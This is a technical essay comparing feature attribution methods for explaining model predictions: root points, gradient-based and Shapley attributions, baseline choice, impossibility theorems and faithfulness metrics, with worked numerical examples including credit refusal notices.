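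LRP's main attraction is that it needs only the input itself. Bach and colleagues contrast it with methods that require a second input for comparison. But LRP still compares the output with a baseline output. Bach and colleagues want each pixel's contribution relative to the state of maximal uncertainty, which they represent by an output of zero. For a classifier that returns probabilities, they first subtract 0.5, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.4, and the relevances explain the distance from an undecided classifier. Zero is a sensible baseline for a classifier with a threshold at zero.

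### Root points

Deep Taylor decomposition makes the comparison explicit. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, start from a root point, an input r where f(r) = 0, and approximate the model by its slopes there:

f(x) = 0 + Σ_p (slope of f in pixel p at r) · (x_p − r_p) + ε

Each term in the sum is a pixel's relevance, and ε is the remainder that the first-order terms don't capture. In the illustration, the root point r for a picture of a building is the same picture with the building blurred out. Because f(r) = 0, the relevances should add up to the same total whether they are meant to reproduce the function's value or its change from r.

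"Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition" calls a heat map conservative if its relevances sum to f(x), positive if none is negative, and consistent if it is both. The paper acknowledges that these properties aren't enough to identify a good explanation, since a map that spreads f(x) evenly over all pixels or assigns all of it to the first pixel is also consistent.

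The Taylor formula may fail to conserve relevance. Take f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. At the root point (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so both relevances are zero and the entire output ends up in the remainder ε. At the root point (1, 0), the slopes are 0 and 1, and the relevances are (0, 1), which sum to the output. The deep version of the method reduces this problem by decomposing each neuron's function, which is much simpler than the whole network's, and passing the relevance back layer by layer.

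The root point can also be chosen freely. Montavon and colleagues recommend one that removes the object and otherwise stays close to x, such as the nearest root. For a smooth function, relevance measured from the nearest root is never negative. The last row of the table gives an example. The neuron's nearest zero is at about a = −6.2 and b = 15.8. Reaching it means raising b by 10.8, so b gets 21.5 points for being lower than it is at the root. This is correct as a comparison with that root, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that having some b is better than having none.

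Searching for the nearest root can also be slow and may fail, and the root may be useless once found. Bach and colleagues add that a nearby root can look identical to the original image, while a straight line towards an image of another class tends to leave the region of realistic images. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) nevertheless recommends a similar baseline for Integrated Gradients, one that lies on the decision boundary and inside the data distribution. In a synthetic example with two features, such a baseline gave only positive attributions, whereas one outside the data gave both positive and negative ones. All-positive attributions are easier to read, but that isn't evidence that they are more accurate, because some features do count against a prediction.

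Attributions measured from a root point, where the model's output is zero, also depend on the constant. With a fixed baseline, adding 10 to the model's output doesn't change the attributions. But the addition moves the root of 50 + 3a − 2b at a = 0 from b = 25 to b = 30, so the contribution of b measured from the root rises from 40 points to 50.

### Gradient times input, and what a bias does to it

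A simpler way to divide an output is to multiply each feature's slope at x by its value. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that these products sum to f(x) in any network without biases whose neurons apply the function max(0, z), known as ReLU. Doubling every input of such a network doubles its output, and in general f(kx) = k·f(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k, and setting k to 1, gives

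Σ_i (slope of f in feature i at x) · x_i = f(x)

Networks of this kind output zero when the input is zero, so there is no constant part to explain, and the output equals its difference from a zero baseline. The gradient is also the same all along the line from zero to x, so Integrated Gradients from that baseline gives the same attributions as gradient times input.

When an active neuron has a bias, gradient times input no longer sums to the neuron's output. Without a bias, the neuron max(0, 3a − 2b) returns 20 at a = 10 and b = 5, and gradient times input gives 30 − 10 = 20. A bias of 50 raises the output to 70 and a bias of −15 lowers it to 5, but the sum stays at 20, so it differs from the output by exactly the bias. With a bias of −25 the neuron switches off, and the output, the slopes and the sum are all zero.

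Srinivas and Fleuret restore the equality by giving the biases their own entries:

f(x) = Σ_i (slope in feature i) · x_i + Σ_j (slope in bias j) · b_j

Here b_j is the j-th bias in the network, and the slope in a bias is how fast the output changes with that bias. For the neuron with a bias of 50, this gives 30 − 10 + 50. A deep network has a bias in nearly every neuron, and each bias receives a share of the output. Srinivas and Fleuret also count implicit biases, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations. They observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones.

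This full-gradient decomposition neither spreads the constant over the features nor needs a baseline, but its entries for the features don't measure differences in the output. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a one-input version of the saturating network that motivated DeepLIFT. At x = 2, the input gets 0, the outer constant gets 1, and the inner constant gets 0. They prefer this result to those of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which depend on a baseline. However, a user couldn't tell from the input's entry of 0 that lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

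The entries can also jump when the output barely changes. The input gets 0.99 at x = 0.99 but 0 at x = 1.01. Shrikumar and colleagues criticised the same kind of jump in max(0, x − 10), where their split between x and the constant is a full-gradient decomposition.

Srinivas and Fleuret also object that gradients stay the same when the bias added to the final output changes. They regard this as a failure because an explanation should change whenever the model's function does. A supporter of the difference target would consider this correct, since the bias does not affect differences between outputs. The objection has force if the explanation has to describe the whole model, but it is much weaker for a feature attribution, because a constant added to every output does not distinguish one feature from another.

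### Completeness and weak dependence

The main theoretical result in the same paper is an impossibility proof about piecewise-linear functions. These functions divide the inputs into regions and apply a linear formula in each, with its own slopes and constant. Every ReLU network is one. A saliency map S(x) here is any list with one number per input feature.

A map S has weak dependence if, within a region, it depends only on the region's slopes and constant and not on where x lies. It is complete if some function φ recovers the output from the map and the input, so that φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every f and x. It is complete with a baseline x₀ if some φ recovers f(x) − f(x₀) from the two inputs and their two maps. In both cases φ must use the map. These definitions are looser than the usual one, which also requires the recovery to be a simple sum.

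Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can have both properties in general. With D features, a linear formula has D slopes and a constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, while the map has only D. Two different formulas must therefore share a map, and no φ can recover the outputs of both throughout the region. (Strictly, the step also needs an assumption such as continuity, because one can interleave the digits of two numbers to make one. No attribution method in use does this.)

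The exceptions to the proof, which Srinivas and Fleuret call corner cases, are its most interesting part for the choice of target. If x and x₀ lie in the same region, the constants cancel, and the slopes alone give the exact difference. The D slopes are therefore enough to compute any difference within a region, but computing the outputs also requires the constant. When x and x₀ lie in different regions, the two constants usually differ and don't cancel, so using differences as the target avoids the problem locally but not for distant baselines.

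Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). All three inputs lie in the region where x₁ has three times the slope of x₂, yet x₂ gets more credit at (1.5, 1.5), which they call counter-intuitive. This result is less counter-intuitive if one reads the numbers as contributions, because most of the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where x₂ has the larger slope.

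The example also doesn't show that the two properties must conflict. None of its formulas has a constant, so it falls under one of the corner cases. Integrated Gradients lacks weak dependence for this function, but the slopes (3, 1) satisfy both properties there, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the output exactly.

For images, a full-gradient decomposition has too many entries to read, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single map, FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale the maps for the input and for each convolutional filter's biases, and add them up. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by any of four other methods. On CIFAR-100, removing the pixels it ranked highest and retraining the classifier lowered accuracy the most. These results support FullGrad's ranking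 of pixels and suggest that biases contain useful information about location, but they do not test the size of any entry. The combined map also no longer sums exactly to the output. FullGrad worked better without the absolute values when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, where signs matter.

### The contrastive argument

The case for cancelling the constant has a philosophical version, which starts from what people want when they ask why. It runs roughly as follows:

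1. To explain an outcome is to say why it happened instead of some other outcome.
2. For a model's prediction, the other outcome is the output at a reference input, or at a group of them.
3. An attribution should therefore divide f(x) − f(r) among the features, and f(r), including any constant, needs no explanation.
4. The person asking should choose the reference r.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) make this argument for attributions based on Shapley values. They draw on philosophy and psychology, including Peter Lipton's account of contrastive explanation and Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory. By their summary, people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one or more normal ones, and which outcomes count as normal may depend on the context and on who is asking. Tim Miller goes further in his 2019 survey of the social sciences, writing that "an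 explanation is always of the form 'Why P rather than Q?'" (quoted in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020), an idea he credits to Lipton.

The word "always" is hard to defend. Someone who asks why she was refused a loan has an obvious contrast in mind. An auditor who asks how the model arrived at 70 may not, and neither does a customer who asks for an itemised bill. They want to see what the total consists of, and a good answer for the auditor is 50 + 30 − 10, with the fixed part listed separately. If an output of zero counts as the contrast, then any account of the full output is contrastive, and the first premise no longer favours differences. If it doesn't count, some requests for explanation have no contrast. Merrick and Taly's restriction to surprising outcomes is easier to accept, and it doesn't require the auditor's question to have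 a contrast.

The second premise has a larger gap. In an ordinary question, a person contrasts outcomes, such as refusal and approval, but an attribution needs an input to compare with, and many inputs lead to approval. Merrick and Taly discuss a student whose essay gets a B+ from grading software. They suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays. This is surely a better reference group, but A− essays differ from hers in many ways, and her question doesn't determine whether to compare her essay with all of them or with the most similar one.

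Even if all four premises are true, they do not rule out a surrogate that reproduces outputs. If its formula is accurate at both x and r, subtracting its output at r from its output at x gives the change in the function's value, and the intercept cancels. The argument does rule out spreading the constant over the features. Every applicant gets the same 50 points, so they cannot help explain why one applicant scored higher than another.

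### Moving the baseline

The usual objection to explaining differences in output is that baselines are arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients attributions from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). The slope of f with respect to each feature is the value of the other feature, so the baseline determines which slopes the method averages.

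The output is 0 at both baselines, so the two attributions divide the same difference of 1. Requiring the baseline to be a root point doesn't help, because every point (t, 0) is a root, and from there the attribution is

((1 − t)/2, (1 + t)/2)

As t varies, this produces every pair of numbers that sums to 1, including (2, −1) at t = −3. The two roots nearest to (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally close. Bach and colleagues suggest averaging in such cases, which gives (1/2, 1/2) again.

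In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model returns 1 for applicants who are male and good at lifting, and 0 for everyone else. In the applicant population, 90% are male and 50% are good lifters. With this population as the reference distribution, KernelSHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting for a man who lifts well. If the reference distribution instead makes all four combinations of the two features equally likely, each feature gets 0.375. Merrick and Taly regard the unequal split as an artefact of the population, since the model uses the features symmetrically. But the split is informative if attributions are read contrastively, as they propose, because being male hardly distinguishes this applicant from the others.

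The choice of baseline can have serious consequences. Suppose a model hires every man and no woman, and 90% of the population is male. The average output is then 0.9, so when a man is compared with the whole population, being male gets an attribution of only 0.10. When he is compared with a woman who lifts equally well, it gets 1. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would want the second number, because the first could make a model that uses nothing but sex look almost fair.

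### Evidence from images and text

For images, the baseline usually stands for missing information, but it is unclear which image contains no information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this problem by applying Integrated Gradients to a classifier trained on ImageNet. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit because they do not differ from the baseline, even when they make up the body of a killer whale. The article describes the same problem in a medical model, where a baseline of 0 gives a blood sugar of 0 no credit for the prediction of high risk, even though that level would be fatal.

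The alternatives have their own faults. The image furthest from x in pixel values avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about x. A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many draws can reduce this problem, but one still has to choose the distribution. These are demonstrations on a few images, and the article says that comparing baselines quantitatively remains difficult.

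*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 500 ImageNet images to compare plain Integrated Gradients with two variants that take other paths from the baseline to the image, Guided Integrated Gradients and the paper's own spectral method. It scores them with DiffID, which is higher when restoring an attribution's top pixels raises the output quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly.

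| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Plain Integrated Gradients scores nearly twice as high with a blurred image as the baseline as it does with a zero image. The ranking of the methods also changes with each baseline, and the proposed method comes second when the baseline is the mean colour. However, the score itself depends on a choice of baseline, because deleting a pixel means replacing it with something, so it isn't a neutral measure.

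Other work suggests that the problem is less severe outside pixel space. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which applies Integrated Gradients to text, all the baselines performed similarly, and the zero baseline was consistently among the best. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies Integrated Gradients to a network's internal feature maps to measure how much human-defined concepts contribute to an image classification. Replacing the all-zero baseline with the dataset mean changed little, and replacing it with random noise caused larger deviations in the deepest layers but largely preserved the ranking of images. A black pixel is still a colour, but an internal feature with no activation is one that the network didn't detect, so zero may be a more natural sign of absence in feature maps.

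### The baseline as part of the question

Merrick and Taly defend the choice of baseline as part of the user's question, much as Yeh and colleagues defend the choice of perturbations. They want users to choose the baseline deliberately, whereas many earlier methods looked for a neutral one. Their best example is a model of hourly bicycle rentals that predicts 210 rentals for nine o'clock one evening. When this prediction is compared with those for all hours in the data, the hour of day gets an average attribution of only 3. The attribution is 140 when the baseline is a group of hours whose average prediction is 28, and −247 when it is a group that averages 375. Nine in the evening is busy compared with some hours and quiet compared with others, so the positive and negative attributions largely cancel in the overall average. The hour of day was still the most important feature in over 60%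 of the individual comparisons.

The average is also unreliable with few references. With 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15, compared with 0.0 to 5.1 for the full test set.

This reply works when someone has asked the question that the baseline represents. For a rejected loan applicant, switching the reference from all applicants to accepted ones raised the attributions of credit score and income from 0.00 to 0.02 each, and the accepted applicants are the ones she would want to be compared with. The reply fails when the baseline is only a technical device. Merrick and Taly themselves report such a case, in a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. With reference values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, nearly all of the attribution went to capital gains, because almost every reference person had some, while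 the person whose prediction was being explained had none, like over 90% of the people in the data.

Black images are closer to this case than to the loan applicant's. Few people want to know why a photograph shows a killer whale instead of a black rectangle. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) avoids choosing a single image by combining several, including black, white and random ones, and weighting each by a fitness score. That may well produce better heat maps, but the comparison then depends on the score, and a user reading the map can no longer tell what the prediction is being compared with.

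## Whether meeting a target tells a user how the model will behave

Supporters of each target claim that meeting it makes an attribution informative about the model. A surrogate that matches outputs should let a user predict outputs nearby, and an attribution that matches differences should show her the effect of each feature. Both claims can fail, usually because the inputs used to produce the explanation differ from the inputs she is asking about.

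### One attribution, opposite slopes

Take a model with a single feature z, and explain its output at z = 1 against a baseline of z = 0. Let the model return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, with a slope of s near the input:

f(z) = 1 + s(z − 1) for z between 0.8 and 1.2

f(z) = z(1 − 0.2s)/0.8 for z between 0 and 0.8

The lower line connects the baseline to the stretch around the input. Because there is only one feature, a complete attribution must assign it the whole difference of 1, whatever s is.

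| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Complete attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| s = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| s = −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| s = 2, output at 0 raised to 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1.2 |

A user deciding whether to raise z to 1.1 sees an attribution of 1 in each of the top three rows, but raising z helps in one row, does nothing in another and hurts in the third. In the bottom row, the model behaves the same near the input as in the top row, but the attribution is negative because the model's output is higher at the baseline than at the input.

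An attribution with the lowest infidelity for changes of up to 0.2 would equal the slope in every row, and so would a linear surrogate that matches outputs over the same range. Both targets give the user what she needs at that distance. KernelSHAP also meets both targets for its own perturbations, but those replace z with its baseline value, so it returns 1, 1, 1 and −2. For this question, the distance to the comparison input matters more than the choice between outputs and differences.

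### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. When the baseline is a distribution, completeness uses the model's average output over that distribution. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the standard family of Shapley-value attributions.

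The user tries to infer how the output depends on one feature within a distance δ of its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two candidate curves, for example a rising line and a falling one. The user sees only the attribution, but she may use any rule, including a random one, to choose between the curves. Her specificity is the probability that she keeps the first curve when the model follows it, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the first curve when the model follows the second. Each is the worst case over all models that follow the relevant curve.

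The main theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline distribution must put some probability outside the interval around the feature's current value, so one training example outside it is enough. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that follow either curve near x and consist of two connected linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule,

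specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin already reaches 1.

The proof shows that for any curve near x and any number φ, some model follows that curve and has an attribution of φ for the feature. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution. If a user who sees that attribution rejects "rising" with probability p, she does so with the same probability for both models, so her specificity is at most 1 − p and her sensitivity is at most p.

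The same result applies to two common uses of attributions. One is algorithmic recourse, where a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve her outcome. The other is checking whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer-trial eligibility rules by Liu and colleagues. The study took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival measure, which does not follow in general.

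The theorem limits how much a user can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is misleading because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.

Since the theorem is about worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of models, f(z) = azⁿ − z, explained at z = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

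The condition in their proposition, that the average of zⁿ under the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, does not guarantee the stated range. A baseline fixed at 0.9 meets the condition for n = 2, but the signs then differ for only about 1% of models. A baseline with mean zero does give the stated range. The exception fits the pattern in the table, since a baseline close to the input leaves little room for the model to behave differently between the two.

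### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might rarely resemble the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test inputs for each. To measure a feature's true effect near an input, they varied the feature's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

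In the recourse test, the simulated user had to decide whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The user answered yes if the attribution was above a threshold, and the researchers tried 40 thresholds. In the spurious-feature test, the user had to decide from the attribution's absolute value whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with small Gaussian noise did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed about as well as guessing.

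The recourse results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. A contribution is negative when the slope is positive but the feature is below its baseline. In the model f = 50 + 3a − 2b, with a baseline of a = 10, a person with a = 8 gets a contribution of −6 from a, although raising a would increase her score. The researchers centred the features, so values fall on both sides of a baseline set at the mean. If the features are symmetric around their means, attributions do no better than chance on this test, even for a linear model. Setting the baseline to each feature's minimum avoids this problem, and Integrated Gradients generally performed better with that baseline.

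The theorem is unaffected, because it allows rules that correct for the sign. The recourse test is also a fair warning to practitioners, because Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions in the same way. But the spurious-feature test is better evidence, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance on it even though it ignores signs.

### What the theorems leave open

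The impossibility result is not a general argument against explaining differences. A complete attribution still gives the correct total difference from the baseline. The result does not apply to a class of linear models, or to attributions fitted to changes within the range the user cares about, because such attributions need not be complete with respect to a distant baseline.

Gradients have no baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can separate features that affect the output from features that do not, for small enough changes to the features. Their result gives one distance for a whole class of models, but no single distance works for all differentiable models. For example, the constant function 0 and the curve 1,000(z − 1)² both have a slope of zero at z = 1, but moving z by 0.1 raises the curve by 10. The distance over which a gradient is reliable depends on how quickly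 the slope changes, which the gradient does not measure.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this limit in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They assume the user already knows f(x) and ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. From the models the user considers possible, they first select those that output f(x) at x, then keep only those that also have the given explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex, where complexity means the set's ability to fit random labels.

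By this definition, an explanation that repeats f(x) is perfectly faithful and completely uninformative. This is a problem for the function-value target if a surrogate reliably reproduces only the output at x. But gradients do no better if the user knows only that the function is differentiable and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1, because one can change the slope of any such function at x by bending it in a tiny region around x, leaving the rest almost unchanged.

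Günther and colleagues show that Shapley attributions are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though the attributions use outputs far from x. The attributions at x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can isolate those inputs in very small leaves and fit any sample of other points.

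Explanations become informative once the user knows more about the model. For Shapley attributions, it is enough to know that the model is a tree of limited depth, given a large enough sample for measuring complexity. For gradients, it is enough to know limits on both the slopes and how fast they change. A developer can also guarantee that within some radius of x the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. The slope then predicts the effect of a move of length h to within βh²/2. If the output is 70, the slope is 3 and β is 0.5, raising the feature by 1 within that radius must give an output between 72.75 and 73.25.

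Any reduction in complexity counts as "informative" here, which is a low bar. "Uninformative" is relative to a very large set of models, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. A gradient may therefore be more useful in practice than these results guarantee, but the user needs evidence about the model beyond the gradient itself to know when it is.

Anyone who can run the model has a simpler option. Suppose she wants to know whether one feature affects the output anywhere within a range of width δ. She can try n random values from the range and see whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, a change of size ε cannot be an arbitrarily narrow spike. Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting it as

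1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

with no false alarms. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance, provided the largest change is not at the edge of the range. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. Knowing L does not rescue complete and linear attributions, since the impossibility result still holds for models with such a limit.

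### Approximation and its neighbourhood

The framework in which Han and colleagues treat eight methods as approximations of the model f by a surrogate g also bears on behaviour. For most of the eight, the loss at an altered input z is one of these:

- Output matching: (f(z) − g(z))²
- Gradient matching: ‖∇f(z) − ∇g(z)‖²

A linear surrogate has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient that best matches the model's gradients over a neighbourhood is their average. That is why methods that average gradients, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, count as gradient matching.

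Output loss and gradient-matching loss support different predictions. For example, the model f(z) = z + 0.01 sin(1000z) is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. The surrogate g(z) = z is within 0.01 of the model's output everywhere, so it predicts every change in output to within 0.02. But the model's slope varies between −9 and 11, while the surrogate's is always 1, so the gradient-matching loss averages about 50. For a user who wants to move z by 0.1, the low output loss is a better indicator of how well the surrogate predicts the change. A surrogate whose gradient matched the model's exactly throughout a connected neighbourhood would also predict every change there, but its outputs could still differ from the model's by a constant.

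Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood of x, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood of x is at least d. One such neighbourhood extends from x to the input where the surrogate does worst.

Outside its fitting neighbourhood, the surrogate can fail at either target. An example is f(z) = z² for z between 0 and 2, explained at z = 1. The tangent 2z − 1 is off by only 0.01 at z = 1.1, but by 1 at z = 2. The line with the smallest worst error over the whole range is 2z − 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5. In squared error, d is therefore 0.25, and the tangent's worst loss is 1. Both lines have a slope of 2, so both predict that the output rises by 2 between z = 1 and z = 2, but it rises by 3.

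The theorem nearly restates the definition of d, and it does not establish how far from x the surrogate stays accurate or how much of the new neighbourhood it gets wrong. For linear models and linear surrogates, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. It still matters in practice because it implies that no explanation is best without a stated neighbourhood. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, observe that the region where a local linear surrogate is accurate is sometimes unspecified, in which case nobody can tell whether the surrogate applies to another input. Han and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on altered inputs held out from fitting, which to their knowledge implementations of LIME do not do.

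An attribution can also miss behaviour because its neighbourhood contains the wrong kind of change. For f(z) = sin(πz) at z = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is kept or set to zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore give the feature an attribution of zero, although raising z to 1.1 lowers the output to −0.31. Han and colleagues use functions like this to argue against on-or-off perturbations for continuous features.

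### What an explanation claims

Stating a neighbourhood does not settle what the attribution's numbers mean. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified until someone says what the explanation claims. A reader can take an attribution as a prediction of how the score changes, a ranking of features, or a selection of the most important few, and it can be accurate on one of these readings but wrong on another.

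They describe a faithfulness measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with x, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They reconstruct eight published measures in this form, and seven of them compare the output at x with the output at an altered input. The exception, insertion, uses only the output at the altered input. Using the change from f(x) instead would rank explanations the same way, because f(x) is the same for all explanations of one prediction.

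Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose the principal reasons given in a US credit refusal notice. They compare the applicant with an approved reference profile and use Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of her available credit) add 4 to her log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whether or not the other problems are present. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally between credit history and utilization.

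| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would remove 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice would. If the utilization figure is a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting that one entry would help her most.

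Shared credit has the advantage of not counting the same effect twice. The Shapley shares sum to the actual difference of 9.5, while the individual reductions sum to 13.5. When either of two bad factors alone is enough to trigger a penalty, individual reductions also give neither factor any credit, whereas Shapley shares give each half. The saturating network that motivated DeepLIFT has the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purpose of helping applicants counts against the Shapley ranking in their example but does not provide a rule to replace it.

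Replacing it is difficult, as the effects of correcting two factors at once show. Ranking factors by their individual reductions would put credit history and utilization on the notice, but correcting both removes only 4. Correcting the two factors selected by the Shapley rule removes 5.5. The best pair is delinquency with one of the interacting factors, which removes 7, and neither ranking selects it. From one number per factor, the applicant cannot learn that correcting her credit history has no further effect once she has corrected utilization.

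The choice of reference is easier to settle. Shanklin and colleagues favour an approved profile close to the approval boundary, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the two examples in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A reference near the boundary also shows her where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues instead illustrate their method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Comparison with such a profile could make an applicant's five inquiries appear to be a reason for refusal even if people who barely qualify typically have five as well.

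This is a good argument, but the guidance does not require such a reference, and the guidance's other example uses the average of all applicants. A profile near the boundary may also differ from the applicant in many ways, so it may still be too distant to show the effect of a small change.

### Which questions need which target

A user needs function values to answer questions about levels, such as whether a similar applicant would reach a score of 72 or whether a lender's formula reproduces its decisions. Dasgupta and colleagues test part of this by asking whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, a property they call consistency. Gradients can fail the test because they omit the constant. In the linear model, every applicant has slopes of 3 and −2, whatever her score. SHAP passes because its attributions sum to f(x) minus a constant that is the same for all inputs.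 But an explanation that passes only lets the user recover the output at x, which she usually knows. To predict outputs for other people, she needs a surrogate with a constant and a stated region where it has been checked.

Slopes suit questions about small changes, such as whether a measurement error could alter a result. They must be reported with the range over which they hold, but they don't need a baseline. An attribution fitted to either outputs or differences can supply these slopes if its perturbations stay within that range. The two targets give the same slopes when the perturbations are centred on x.

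Attributing a difference from a reference to the features explains why one case came out differently from another, as when an applicant compares herself with people who barely qualified. How a method divides that difference among the features still depends on how it treats joint effects. The sign of a feature's contribution is not advice about which way to change that feature.

A standard attribution is most likely to mislead an applicant when she uses it to decide what to change. The changes she can make are often too large for the slope at x to predict their effects, and a comparison with a single distant reference gives little information about the effect of each one. She needs to know how much each change she could make, alone or in combination, would alter the output. If there are four factors and each is either corrected or not, there are only 15 possible changes, including combinations,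 so the lender could run the model on all of them and report the results.

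## What evaluation metrics show about the two targets

Most comparisons of attribution methods use automatic scores rather than judgments from applicants or auditors. A researcher alters an input, runs the model and compares its response with the attribution. Such scores could in principle show which target leads to better explanations, but the published ones depend much more on how much the researcher changes the input and on the units of the attribution than on whether they compare outputs or changes in output.

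### Dividing the error by the change

Xu-Darme and colleagues compute a causal score for a heat map by using the map's values as the slopes of an anchored surrogate, so the score measures the average error in predicted changes. They object that this error doesn't account for how stable the model is near the image. Any map that predicts small changes has a small error where the output barely changes, whether or not it describes the model, while even a fairly good map can have a large error where the output changes a lot.

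Their alternative, Local Relative Correctness (LRC), divides each error by the actual change:

LRC(x) = E[ |g(x′) − f(x′)| / (|f(x) − f(x′)| + η²) ]

Here g is the surrogate, x′ is a nearby image, and η is a constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows the effect on two made-up predictions.

| Actual change | Predicted change | Absolute error | LRC, tiny η | LRC, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
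| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

The first prediction is four times too large and the second is only a fifth too small, but the first has a much lower absolute error. With a tiny η, the relative score ranks the second as better. A blank map, which predicts no change, has a relative score of about 1, so any map that scores above 1 is worse than no explanation.

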